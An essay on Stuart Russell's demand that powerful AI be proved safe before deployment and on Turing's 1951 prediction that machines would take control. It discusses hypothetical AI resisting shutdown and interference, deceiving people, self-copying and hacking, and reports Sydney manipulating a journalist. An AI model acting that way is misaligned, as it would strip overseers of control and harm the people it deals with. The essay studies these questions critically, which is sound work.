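# Stuart Russell's demand that powerful AI be proved safe before deployment, and Turing's 1951 warning

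## What does Russell ask for before a powerful AI system is deployed?

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He argues that the developer of a powerful AI system must show that it is safe before deploying it. "Proof-before-deployment principle" is a convenient label for this rule, which Russell has not given a fixed name. He has worded the rule in several ways, however, and "proof" in his texts can mean anything from a regulator's certificate to a mathematical theorem.

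Russell studied at Oxford, earned his doctorate at Stanford and has taught at Berkeley since the 1980s. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook of the field. More than 1,300 universities in 118 countries use it, according to the publisher's count in Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). He has worked on AI for about fifty years. When interviewers call him a sceptic, he objects that an engineer who keeps nuclear reactors from exploding is not a sceptic about nuclear power.

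### Building a system and deploying it

AI research has aimed from the start at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every relevant respect. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all mental tasks. Testifying to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, Russell asked how people can "maintain power, forever, over entities" that will become more powerful than humans (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). He had spent the previous decade researching this question, known as the control problem. He also cited a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, warned that people should expect thinking machines to take control.

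Russell traces much of the difficulty to what he calls the standard model, which he describes in *If We Succeed* (2022). In this model, people build a machine to pursue a fixed objective that they supply, such as checkmate for a chess program or a destination for a navigation app. This works as long as the objective is exactly right, but in the wider world it seldom is. His usual example is the software that selects posts on social media. Its makers set it to maximise clicks, and he argues that it learned to do so by manipulating users. A much more capable machine with a slightly wrong objective could resist interference, gather resources and deceive people, because doing so would help it reach that objective.

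Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to imitate human writing. Russell thinks it reasonable to expect that the models pick up human-like goals from this training, but he told the senators that nobody could find out what those goals were.

ChatGPT also illustrates the difference between building and deploying a system. OpenAI built it by adjusting the 175 billion parameters of a network until it predicted text well, then training the network further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers. Deploying a system means putting it to use outside the setting in which its makers built and tested it, whether they release it to the public, sell it to other firms or use it inside their own company. A rule that covers only deployment leaves developers free to build anything, and Russell does not always apply his requirement at the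 same stage.

### The wording from the textbook to 2026

The first edition of the textbook, in the mid-1990s, ended by asking what would happen if the field succeeded, long before Russell proposed the rule. He recalled in January 2026 that dangerous systems had seemed very far off at the time, and that he had expected researchers to find safeguards with real guarantees along the way. He began to take the question seriously during a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014, when he could imagine a route to AGI taking shape and had to ask how people would stay in control. His answer, set out in the 2022 essay, is that engineers should design machines that are uncertain what people want and therefore defer to them. By 2023 he was also asking for a legal duty on companies.

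Russell introduced this demand to the senators by comparing AI with other risky technologies that governments already regulate: nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and, half in jest, sandwiches. He told them that each product "must demonstrably meet specified safety criteria before it can be deployed or sold". The provider has to show that it does. Under his proposal, a system stays off the market if nobody knows how to produce that evidence. "If that's not possible, so be it," his testimony reads. In his spoken opening statement, *AI Regulation* (2023), Russell answered "This is no excuse" to the anticipated complaint that developers cannot prevent some kinds of bad behaviour because of the way language models work.

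In the same testimony, Russell admitted that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence, or how to identify the earlier systems that might lead to them. He therefore proposed basic requirements for all AI systems, with a list of unacceptable behaviours such as self-copying and breaking into other computers. A system that showed any of these would have to leave the market at once, and its provider might pay a fine. Providers would also have to build in an effective way to shut down the system and all its copies. Much of this would take effect only after something had gone wrong, so it is weaker than the principle he had just stated.

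Less than five months later, Russell closed part of that gap. His *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), for a Senate forum on 6 December, concentrated on the principle that developers should bear the burden of proof. They must now "demonstrate rigorously to regulators" that a system is safe before they release it. For the list of unacceptable behaviours, which he now called red lines, he asked for "proofs" in advance that a system would not show them. He still considered "safe" on its own "too general and ill-defined a requirement". He described the red lines as necessary but not sufficient for safety, so a developer could satisfy the enforceable part of the December proposal with a system that was still dangerous.

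In 2025 Russell signed a shorter and more drastic text, the thirty-word *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in force until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports doing so. O'Brien's Associated Press report, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (2025), establishes that the statement was launched on 22 October 2025, though the institute's list of open letters dates it 22 September 2025 and the web version of its press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), is dated March 2026.

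In a comment attached to his signature, Russell wrote, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He called it a proposal to require "adequate safety measures" for a technology that its developers say has a significant chance of causing human extinction. He repeated the point to a German business newspaper in January 2026, saying that AGI must not come until it is clear how to make it safe, in a way that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. Asked what rules he would impose on companies working towards AGI or superintelligence, he said they must prove the system safe and beneficial to people.

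This reading is hard to square with the statement's wording. A prohibition with conditions for lifting it is still a prohibition until someone meets them, and this one covers development, which ordinary product-safety rules do not. Hardin's release also quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as claiming that experts want to ban the race to superintelligence. Russell's reading is easier to defend if by a moratorium he means one of fixed length, which ends on a set date whatever anyone has learned by then. The 2025 prohibition would end when the required evidence is available. He seems to regard it as his usual rule applied to the most dangerous systems, though other signatories need not see it that way.

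Russell made this demand most recently in September 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Russell, by then president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, answered him in *The Guardian*. According to a Ukrainian account of the reply, InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) (roughly, "Don't slow down, certify"), he wanted new systems to pass their tests and be confirmed safe before launch, as new aircraft are. In this account, he says that if certifying an aircraft takes more than a year, so be it. The phrase recalls 2023, but he conceded more then, accepting that a provider might never be able to show safety, whereas the aircraft example involves only a delay.

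### What stays constant and what shifts

| Text | Who must show safety | Before what | To what standard | Which systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, July 2023 | The provider | Deployment or sale | Demonstrably meets specified criteria | All AI systems |
| Russell, December 2023 | The developer, to regulators | Release | Rigorous demonstration; proofs for red lines | All AI systems |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Nobody in particular | Development | Broad scientific consensus, with public support | Superintelligence |
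| Newspaper interview, January 2026 | The company | The arrival of AGI | Proof of safety and benefit that convinces scientists | AGI and superintelligence |
| InternetUA, September 2026 | The developer, to a certifying body | Launch | Passes its tests and obtains certification | New AI systems |

In every row, the evidence must come first, and without it the system may not go ahead. When Russell speaks for himself, he puts the burden of proof on the company, which must supply the evidence and loses if it falls short. Only the 2025 statement, a collective text, does not say who bears that burden. Russell repeatedly cites aviation, and he never accepts difficulty or delay as a reason to let a system through. In the July testimony, he applies a similar idea to computer hardware. Today's machines run any program that isn't known to be malicious, and he would like them to run only programs known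 to be safe.

Russell's demand varies most in whether it blocks a system's release or its development, and this appears to depend on how powerful the system is. He gave both versions in a single 2023 podcast interview with the World Economic Forum. Speaking about the chatbots then in use, he said that a company unable to make its system follow the rules "can't release the system". He said that companies should not be developing AGI at all unless they already know how to keep control of it. He compared going ahead without that knowledge to failing to work out how to contain a nuclear reaction and then generating electricity from uncontained explosions.

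For the most capable systems, Russell wants the control problem solved before anyone builds them, not just before deployment. A chatbot that nobody outside the company uses can do only limited harm, but a system able to escape its makers' control might do so in the laboratory, before anyone considered releasing it. As Russell put it in the same interview, "once you lose control, you don't get it back".

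This creates a difficulty that he has not resolved. If ordinary systems face a test at release and AGI faces one before construction, somebody has to decide which kind a system will be before it is built. Russell told the senators that nobody could draw a similar line. The definitions don't help much either. Hardin's press release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks", whereas the preamble to the statement uses "essentially all cognitive tasks". A machine that beat everyone at two-thirds of mental work and failed at the rest would be a superintelligence only under the first definition.

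The change from "provider" in July 2023 to "developer" in December could decide who is liable. A firm that sells a service built on another firm's model is a provider but not the model's developer. An open-source model, which anyone can copy and run, may have thousands of users and no seller. For such models, Russell proposed in December that every copy should register itself and carry code that lets a regulator shut it down.

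### "Beyond reasonable doubt"

The well-known standard that AI systems should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols strict enough that any system following them would meet that standard. Russell signed the letter and defended it in interviews, but the phrase does not occur in his Senate testimony, his opening statement, his December statement or his comment on the superintelligence statement, so it is a paraphrase of his own position.

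His closest equivalent is the December demand that developers "demonstrate rigorously" that their systems are safe. Russell uses stronger language in the summaries of both Senate texts, where he writes that people do not know how to ensure "with absolute certainty" that AGI systems remain safe. Taken literally, that is stricter than the criminal standard, since a jury may convict despite a far-fetched doubt. However, he uses the words to explain why AGI would be so dangerous at present, not to define the test that a developer must pass. He has since wavered on whether any risk is acceptable. In January 2026 he suggested that the acceptable risk of human extinction was probably zero, but in September, according to InternetUA, he would tolerate a risk of losing control of about one in 100 million per year.

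The open letter is less strict than it sounds. A footnote to its reasonable-doubt sentence cites the OECD's AI principles as legal precedent. Under those principles, adopted by a group of mostly rich countries, AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". A system with a real but reasonable risk would meet that standard, though it might well fail the letter's reasonable-doubt test.

In his opening statement of July 2023, Russell said that researchers would eventually develop AI that is "provably safe and beneficial" and that governments could then make it compulsory. Until then, he said, the public must rely on regulation and a culture of safety. Yet by December he wanted proofs about the red lines as a minimum condition of release. He did not specify whether he meant mathematical proofs or evidence good enough to satisfy a regulator. Mathematical proofs would be far harder to supply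 for a company whose engineers cannot explain how their own model works.

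## What did Turing say in 1951?

Russell quotes a warning from the last paragraph of Turing's short lecture *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). The rest of the lecture is about how to build a machine that learns. Turing also raised the prospect of machines that outdo people, though more cautiously, in a radio talk that year, *Can Digital Computers Think?* Writers often attribute the lecture's warning to his most famous paper on machine intelligence, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which contains no such warning.

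Turing was in his late thirties in 1951. In 1936 he had described a universal machine, a single device that could do the work of any other calculating machine, given the right instructions. During the war he had worked on German ciphers at Bletchley Park. In 1948 he moved to Manchester University, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, expected him to plan software for its pioneering computer.

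### A lecture without a firm date

Turing gave the lecture on The '51 Society, a discussion programme that the BBC Home Service produced at its Manchester studio, according to the introduction to the lecture by Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers. A guest spoke first and a panel then discussed the talk. The regular panellists included Max Newman, the professor of mathematics at Manchester, the philosopher Michael Polanyi, and Peter Hilton, a younger mathematician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park. Newman and Polanyi had been arguing with Turing about machine intelligence for some time. Turing knew that his opinion was unpopular. His biographer Andrew Hodges relates in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950* that he happily called himself a heretic.

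King's College, Cambridge, holds the typescripts of *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, and its catalogue dates them only "c. 1951". The '51 Society programme was named after the year it first aired, so the lecture can't be earlier than 1951. It could be later, since the programme ran for several years. In *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery*, a chapter of her biography of her son, Sara Turing calls his talk of 15 May 1951 his first broadcast. If she was right, and the '51 Society lecture was broadcast, then it came after that date. Her account isn't fully reliable, though, because she places the May talk second in its series and omits the physicist Douglas Hartree, who opened it.

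The journal *Philosophia Mathematica* printed the lecture in 1996, 42 years after Turing's death, and Copeland included it in his collection *The Essential Turing* in 2004. The 1950 paper appeared at once in a leading philosophy journal and became one of the most cited works in the field, so a reader who half remembers a remark by Turing about intelligent machines will naturally look there. Both texts also propose educating a simple machine instead of programming a finished mind. In the paper, Turing compares an inventive mind to an atomic pile above its critical size, in which one idea sets off many more, and *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* interprets this as a description of machine intelligence growing rapidly.

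This misattribution changes the meaning, because in the 1950 paper Turing made fun of the worry that he is quoted as expressing. He hoped that machines would compete "with men in all purely intellectual fields", and he didn't predict that they would take control. He did discuss the fear of what thinking machines might do, but as an objection to his view. He called it the "heads in the sand" objection and thought it too weak to need refuting. He suggested that people who felt it needed consolation, perhaps from the transmigration of souls.

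### Why an inventive machine makes mistakes

Turing opens the lecture with a slogan he plans to attack: "You cannot make a machine to think for you". He grants that it is true of ordinary commercial machinery, which does one job repeatedly, quickly and reliably. But mathematical logicians know that a machine can, in principle, check whether a formal proof is valid, or search for a proof or disproof of a given formula. If neither exists, the search never ends, and Turing had helped to show in the 1930s that no mechanical method settles every such question. He accepts that any machine of this kind, however it is built, will fail to answer some questions that a mathematician could answer.

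Turing then says that, despite this weakness, such a machine never gives a wrong answer unless it breaks down, whereas mathematicians make a certain proportion of mistakes. He believes that mathematicians cannot avoid this risk if they are also to find entirely new methods now and then. His only support is the observation that the most reliable people seldom find really new methods. He had made the same point more sharply to the London Mathematical Society in 1947: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

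This is a generalisation from experience, with an exception where a reliable check exists, because a machine can then guess freely and release only the guesses that pass. The proof-checking machine that Turing has just described could do this for an inventive but careless partner. The exception is narrow because most questions people ask one another have no such checker. On those questions it is plausible, as he claims, that a machine that tries unfamiliar approaches will sometimes be wrong, and that nothing will catch every error before it matters.

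Turing argues that engineers can build machines that simulate the human mind very closely. These machines would make mistakes and sometimes produce new and interesting statements, and on the whole their output would deserve about as much attention as a person's. He admits he cannot make this claim exact. Producing every true statement sooner or later would not be enough, because a machine that printed all possible statements would do that, and its output would be worthless.

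Turing says a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any given range of tests, but this wouldn't settle the matter either. Its limits would still show because it would keep making the same sort of mistake, unable to correct itself or learn from anyone else's argument. So he wants a machine that learns from experience.

### The schoolmaster and the two keys

Turing suggests starting with a comparatively simple machine and letting suitable experiences make it more elaborate. Choosing the experiences well, which he calls education, would speed this up. He says a designer could cheat by arranging the lessons to build the machine into a form fixed in advance, which would be almost as bad as hiding a man inside it.

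To rule this out, Turing divides the work between a schoolmaster and a mechanic. A competent schoolmaster teaches the machine by exchanging typed messages with it, and the machine spends most of its time on games such as chess, Go and perhaps bridge. The schoolmaster must not know in detail how the machine works. The mechanic who built it can keep it running, but he must not teach it. If he suspects a fault, he can return the machine to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons. Turing adds that nobody would bother with these restrictions during experiments, since their only purpose is to check the mechanic's honesty.

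In the lecture, the schoolmaster's ignorance is a rule of the demonstration, but in 1950 Turing had described this as a normal result of teaching a machine. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though the teacher might still predict its behaviour to some extent. He also thought that a learned process could never give complete certainty of result, because if it did, the machine could not unlearn it. Turing didn't regard the teacher's ignorance or the machine's fallibility as a fault.

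Turing also sketches the mechanism in the lecture. The machine's memory is a list, in order of time, of everything said to it or by it and every move it has made in its games. The machine also has what Turing calls indexes of experiences. One index might list words and the times they occurred, and another might list patterns of stones on part of a Go board. When the machine has to choose, it looks up features of its present situation, finds what it did in similar situations, and checks whether the outcome was good or bad. If the precedents disagree, a crude rule will do at first, such as following the majority. Later the machine might investigate the problem for itself and find a better rule.

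This works only if the machine has some way to tell a good outcome from a bad one. Turing gives the schoolmaster two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine gradually learns to treat other things as desirable or undesirable because they have regularly accompanied one of the keys. For example, it might learn to take certain signs of the schoolmaster's anger so seriously that he no longer needs to punish it. Engineers now use the term "reinforcement learning" for training by reward and penalty. The rankings of answers that helped train ChatGPT serve much the same purpose as Turing's keys. Turing doesn't consider whether a clever machine might learn to appear to do what the schoolmaster wants without doing it.

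Finally, Turing wants each machine to have a random element, a tape carrying equal numbers of noughts and ones in random order. The machine consults the tape when it makes choices, so its upbringing does not wholly determine its behaviour. He also sees a use for the tape in experiments. Suppose the experimenters secretly dictate the machine's choice at ten points, each with two options. A machine left to chance would have a one in 1,024 probability of making the same ten choices, so if the assisted machine turns out well, roughly one unassisted machine in a thousand should do as well by luck. Turing calls this a loose estimate, partly because nobody can measure precisely how far a machine has developed.

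### The last paragraph

Turing assumes, "for the sake of argument", that such machines are possible, and asks what would follow if people built them. He expects great opposition, unless religious toleration has advanced since Galileo's day. He also expects opposition from intellectuals who fear for their jobs, but thinks they are probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say" and in keeping up with the standard the machines set.

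Turing says that once machine thinking had started, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He adds that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He ends the lecture by concluding that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". For how this would happen, he refers his listeners to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

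Turing's two considerations give more support to his claim about intelligence than to his claim about control. A machine that does not die need not lose what it has learned, and machines that talk to one another can pool their discoveries, which helps explain why people would fall behind. Turing "therefore" expects the machines to take control, but he does not say what they would want, what means they would have, or why people would let them. His only explanation is the reference to Butler, whose book his mother remembered as a particular favourite of his late teens.

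### What happens to the machines in *Erewhon*

Samuel Butler's 1872 satirical novel *Erewhon* follows a traveller who crosses a mountain range into an unknown country. Its people have hardly any machinery, and his watch alarms them. He later learns that some centuries earlier their technology had been more advanced than Europe's. Then a professor wrote a treatise, the "Book of the Machines", which argued that machines would eventually replace the human race.

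The professor reasons from evolution. Machines have little or no consciousness now, but the same was true of the early forms of life from which conscious animals evolved, and machines are improving far faster than animals ever did. He fears how fast machines are turning into something else, not the machines that already exist, and asks whether it would be safer to forbid further progress while people still can. To the objection that machines cannot reproduce without human help, he replies that clover needs bees to reproduce, yet nobody concludes that it has no reproductive system.

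In the treatise, machines gain control without a revolt. People keep improving them because each improvement gives them an advantage, and anyone who refuses falls behind those who accept. People come to depend on machines to stay alive and spend more of their days fueling and repairing them. The machines go from servants to masters in steps too small for anyone to notice, and people may live comfortably under their control.

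In Erewhon, the machines never take control. The professor's treatise persuades the country, although another writer replies that machines are only extra human limbs. The Erewhonians destroy every invention of the previous 271 years and forbid new ones, and a civil war nearly ruins them. Turing does not mention the ban. When he speaks of machines taking control in the way that Butler "mentioned", he must mean the professor's forecast, because in the story people stop the machines first.

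It is unclear whether Butler meant any of this seriously. In his preface to the revised edition, he recalled that the part of the novel he wrote first was an article, "Darwin among the Machines", which he published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863 under the name Cellarius. Reviewers thought the chapters on machines were meant to make Darwin's theory look absurd, which he denied. Turing closed his lecture by pointing to a prediction that a satire attributes to an invented professor, and did not say how much of it he himself believed.

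### The broadcast of 15 May 1951

The radio talk has a much clearer history. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, lists Turing as the third of five speakers, after Hartree and Newman. The BBC broadcast the talk on 15 May 1951 and repeated it on 3 July. It aired on the Third Programme, a serious cultural service that drew about one per cent of radio listeners. In 1949 a typical Third Programme broadcast had around 90,000 listeners. No sound recording survives, but Turing's annotated typescript and the BBC's transcript do.

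Turing's main aim in the talk was to defend the description of computers as brains. He started from the idea of a universal machine and argued that if an animal's brain is a machine whose behaviour someone could in principle calculate, then a digital computer with enough storage and speed could be programmed to imitate it. He thought this would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer, and he conceded that nobody knew what program to write. He still thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that people would find it extremely difficult to tell its answers from a man's.

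Much of the series discussed a remark by Ada Lovelace, who had written in the 1840s about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She held that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Jones found that in the first three talks, Hartree agreed with her, Newman had reservations, and Turing rejected what listeners usually took her to mean, that a machine can do only what its programmers understand. Turing agreed that a computer follows its orders, but denied that the people who give them must know what will result, any more than a gardener must understand germination before planting a seed. He said, "We must not always expect to know what the computer is going to do", and thought people should be pleased when it surprised them, as a teacher is pleased when a pupil goes beyond the lesson.

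Turing discusses the danger near the end, after turning from rational objections to irrational ones. He says many people oppose the idea of a thinking machine "simply because they do not like the idea", and he can see why they find it unpleasant. A thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species.

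In his remark about turning off the power, Turing supposes that people could keep control of the machines this way and says they would still feel humbled. He doesn't propose a switch as a safeguard or predict that machines would defeat one. The sentence is about human pride, though his "even if we could" leaves open whether people could keep control.

He then compares the danger with the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake mankind, which nobody worries about because it would take millions of years. He says the new danger is much closer. If it comes at all, it will almost certainly come "within the next millennium", and it is "certainly something which can give us anxiety". This warning is a good deal weaker than the one in the lecture, where Turing says that machines would soon outstrip people once machine thinking had begun, and would take control at some later stage. In the broadcast,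 he says that machines may never outstrip people, allows a thousand years for it to happen, and doesn't say that they would rule.

### Warning, prediction or satire

Early listeners disagreed about how to take Turing. In the only review Jones could find, Martin Armstrong of the BBC's weekly *The Listener* attributed the worry about where thinking machines would leave people to the many who dislike the idea of such machines, rather than to Turing himself. The script partly supports this reading, since Turing introduces the worry as one reason for that dislike. But he speaks in his own voice in the sentences on the pig and the rat, where he calls the prospect a danger.

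Later scholars have often read Turing's warning as mainly humorous. Copeland wrote in *The Essential Turing* that the vision of computers taking control was no doubt "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot argued in 2015 that Turing was gently mocking panic about machines, although she allowed that the mockery was partly serious.

In a more recent interpretation, from 2023, the irony is satire aimed at intellectuals who guard their own importance. The evidence for that target is good, because Turing returned to it for years. In his 1947 lecture he predicted that the experts who planned a computer's work might resist losing their jobs to it by surrounding that work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". In a 1948 report he wrote that intellectual people were as unwilling as anyone to admit a rival to the human mind, and had more to lose. He made a similar remark in the 1950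 paper. On this interpretation, the intellectuals who fear for their jobs in the last paragraph of the 1951 lecture are its real subject, and Turing would have welcomed their fall. He imagined that individuals would own and educate machines, which would spread power more widely.

There is much less evidence for the second half of this interpretation. Turing never says he hoped machines would spread power, and the case for it rests on scattered hints, such as a joke Newman remembered about proud owners repeating the funny things their machines had said that morning. The satire also doesn't rule out a serious prediction. Turing writes of "our" feeble powers, and in the broadcast the whole species feels humbled, so machines would overtake the people who enjoyed the joke as well as its targets. Denis Williams, a fellow mathematician who knew him at King's, recalled that with Turing "jest and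 earnestness were often closely intermingled". Turing most likely believed the prediction, at least as a possibility worth stating on the radio, and enjoyed the offence it would give.

So "warning" is a fair word for the broadcast, where Turing speaks of danger and anxiety. It fits the lecture less well. There he says we should expect machines to take control, but he never says this would be bad, and his tone is as even as when he describes the schoolmaster's keys.

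Turing does not ask anyone to stop in either text. He proposes no rule for builders, no test that a machine must pass before people use it, and no limit on what they may attempt. His remarks about opposition tend to favor building the machines. In the lecture he likens resistance to the religious intolerance that Galileo met, and in the 1948 report he had dismissed two objections to intelligent machines, wounded human pride and the charge of impiety, as "purely emotional". He ends the broadcast, a few sentences after mentioning the danger, by recommending the attempt to build a thinking machine because it would help people find out how they themselves think.

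## How does Russell use Turing's warning, and does the lecture support it?

Russell often shows audiences the same two sentences from Turing's lecture. They open the slides for his talk *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, and he presented them to the US Senate twice in 2023. In the first sentence, Turing expects that machines, once they could think, would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The second, which follows an ellipsis, is his conclusion: "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control."

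### What the dots replace

The ellipsis replaces one sentence, in which Turing says the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Russell also ends a sentence early, cutting Turing's mention of *Erewhon*, and omits the start of the paragraph, where Turing assumes only "for the sake of argument" that such machines are possible.

The sentence Russell omits gives little reason to expect machines to rule, so Turing's argument loses little without it. But the cut changes the meaning of "therefore", which now comes straight after "our feeble powers", so Turing seems to infer control from superior intelligence alone. He may have had that inference in mind, but it was Russell who wrote it down, many years later.

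Some readers also find a joke in the missing sentence. In a blog article, Oxford University Press (2018) presented it as Turing's mockery of gloomy forecasts about machine intelligence. The article paired it with his quip that a machine's sonnet would be best appreciated by another machine, which it took as mockery of the hopeful forecasts. A senator who had only Russell's excerpt could not have noticed the humour. A reporter for Prospect magazine who attended the first of Russell's BBC Reith Lectures did wonder about the tone of Turing's remarks, adding "if indeed fear it was".

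The loss of Butler matters more. In the treatise in *Erewhon*, people gradually lose control by becoming dependent on machines, and may be comfortable afterwards. Butler had gone further in an 1863 newspaper article, quoted in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of ideas about evolving machines. He forecast that man would probably be "better off in his state of domestication" under the machines' "beneficent rule", though it is unclear how seriously he meant this. Russell, however, quoted Turing's conclusion in *What will happen if we succeed with artificial intelligence?*, a speech at a Kavli Prize banquet in Oslo, and explained it as "Hurt, in other words, and lots of it." Turing's lecture doesn't support that explanation. Machines in control might well hurt people, but showing that they would requires an argument about what they would be trying to do, and Turing offers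 none.

### Did Turing think the problem insoluble?

In July 2023 Russell put the control problem to the senators and told them that Turing "answered this question in 1951". That December he wrote that Turing "viewed the problem as insoluble". In a 2024 talk to safety researchers, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he suggested how Turing reached that view. People have power over the world because of their intelligence, so more intelligent machines would be more powerful than people, and Turing would have asked how people could keep power over them forever. The answer Russell gives is "Obviously, we can't." He introduces this account with "I think", which is fair for a conjecture about Turing's reasoning, but he did not hedge the December statement in this way.

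Turing doesn't ask Russell's question in the lecture. He makes a forecast, and someone can expect an outcome without believing that nothing could prevent it, as a doctor may expect a heavy smoker to fall ill. Turing knew what it takes to show that a problem has no solution, having done so in mathematics in the 1930s, but he doesn't attempt it here. The best evidence for Russell's reading is that Turing suggests no remedy and that "have to expect" sounds resigned. In the May broadcast, however, he did not rule out people keeping the machines subservient.

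Russell has not kept to one reading of Turing either. In an interview clip, AI Podcast Clips' *The Control Problem of Super-Intelligent AI*, he treats the lecture and the broadcast as one radio talk and the remark about turning off the power as a hope. "Actually he was wrong about that," he says, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would not let anyone switch it off. Turing is too optimistic in that account, but too pessimistic in the abstract of a talk at Oxford, published by the Institute for Ethics in AI (2025): "right to express concern but wrong to think that doom is inevitable". Turing did not predict doom or call anything inevitable. The pessimistic reading provides a useful contrast to Russell's own proposal for machines that stay under control, but the lecture offers little support for it.

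Turing might even have disliked Russell's question, "how do we maintain power, forever". *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) develops the reading of the lecture as a satire on intellectuals who guard their position. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) adds that Turing feared powerful people would try to undermine intelligent machines to stay dominant. If this is right, Russell's question comes close to the attitude Turing was mocking. The evidence for Turing's political hopes is thin, so this argument is tentative, but it is a reason not to present him as an early campaigner for human control.

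### The unanswered email

Russell told the senators that people had largely ignored Turing's warning. He compared this to an alien civilisation emailing to say it would arrive in 50 years and getting the reply "Humanity is currently out of the office."

The charge of neglect is only partly right as history. Turing's lecture was published in 1959, in his mother's biography of him, but it probably had few readers before a journal reprinted it in 1996. Others also voiced the worry early. According to *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1953 that he found Butler's chapters on machines "disturbingly prophetic". The mathematician Norbert Wiener became alarmed when he saw a draughts program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel. In the AI Podcast Clips interview, Russell credits Wiener with the warning that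 people must be certain that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Russell's argument owes far more to that warning than to Turing's lecture. Still, he can make the charge of neglect from experience, since he raised the question in his textbook in the 1990s but didn't start working on it seriously for almost twenty years.

The 50 years are Russell's invention. Turing says "at some stage" in the lecture and allows a thousand years in the broadcast.

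A more serious fault in the comparison is that people can choose whether to build thinking machines, whereas aliens would come whatever people did. Russell recognises this in the 2024 talk, where he calls it a "conceptual trap" to treat AI systems as if a spaceship had landed and researchers had to make its contents safe. His proof-before-deployment principle requires that people be able to refuse a system a licence, which they could not do with arriving aliens.

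### What Russell adds to the forecast

Turing left out what the machines would want and why people could not stop them. Russell supplies both. He does not number his steps, but they can be set out like this:

1. Developers will build machines that are more capable than people.
2. Intelligence confers power, so these machines could get their way against people.
3. The machines will pursue objectives.
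4. People will misstate those objectives or, with trained language models, will not know what they are.
5. A capable machine with an objective has reason to stop people from interfering.
6. So if developers go on building machines this way, people will probably lose control of them.
7. People may never get that control back.

Turing simply assumed that people would build such machines, while Russell expects financial incentives to ensure that they do. In 2024 he estimated the value of AGI to be at least about 15 quadrillion dollars, and compared it to a magnet that pulls harder as developers get closer.

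To link intelligence to power, Russell often uses what he calls the gorilla problem. A few million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the human line, and the gorillas' survival now depends on what people decide. People did not need to hate gorillas for this to happen. But this is only one case, and humans had hands, language and large numbers as well as good brains. Russell's definition of intelligence supports the link better. He calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, so a machine more intelligent than people in every relevant respect will also be better at winning a conflict with them. The definition doesn't settle whether a particular system is intelligent in this demanding sense or just very good at mathematics and programming.

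The claim about objectives comes from the standard model, an approach that Russell points out is much older than AI. Statisticians minimise a loss function and control engineers minimise a cost function, and in both cases somebody outside the system specifies the function. He illustrates the danger with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold. The gods, who correspond to the machine, granted exactly that, and Midas died in misery after his food, drink and family turned to gold. Similarly, a machine told to prevent climate change might get rid of the people who cause it. Russell accepts that somebody could in theory state the full range of human concerns correctly in advance, but he thinks it extremely unlikely in practice.

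Turing comes nearest to this in the broadcast, where he remarks that people need not know what their orders to a machine will lead to. This did not worry him; in the script Jones quotes, he is inclined to credit a machine with originality if it does something interesting that nobody anticipated.

A misstated objective need not lead to disaster. People often give one another incomplete instructions with little harm, because the listener fills in the gaps and usually can't do much damage. Russell therefore also needs to claim that a powerful machine magnifies small errors in its objective. His main real example is the software that selects posts on social media. He admitted to the senators that the evidence of this software manipulating users comes from theory and simulations, because the companies' secrecy rules out large experiments.

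Language models raise a different problem, because nobody gives them an objective in the ordinary sense. In his July 2023 testimony, Russell explains that people choose their words to serve goals, such as winning an election or persuading somebody to marry them. A model that learns to imitate those choices will probably learn the goals too, as "modes" that something in a conversation can switch on. His example is Sydney, an early version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's search engine. It produced pages of love declarations to the journalist Kevin Roose and urged him to leave his wife, while he tried to change the subject to garden rakes. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts.

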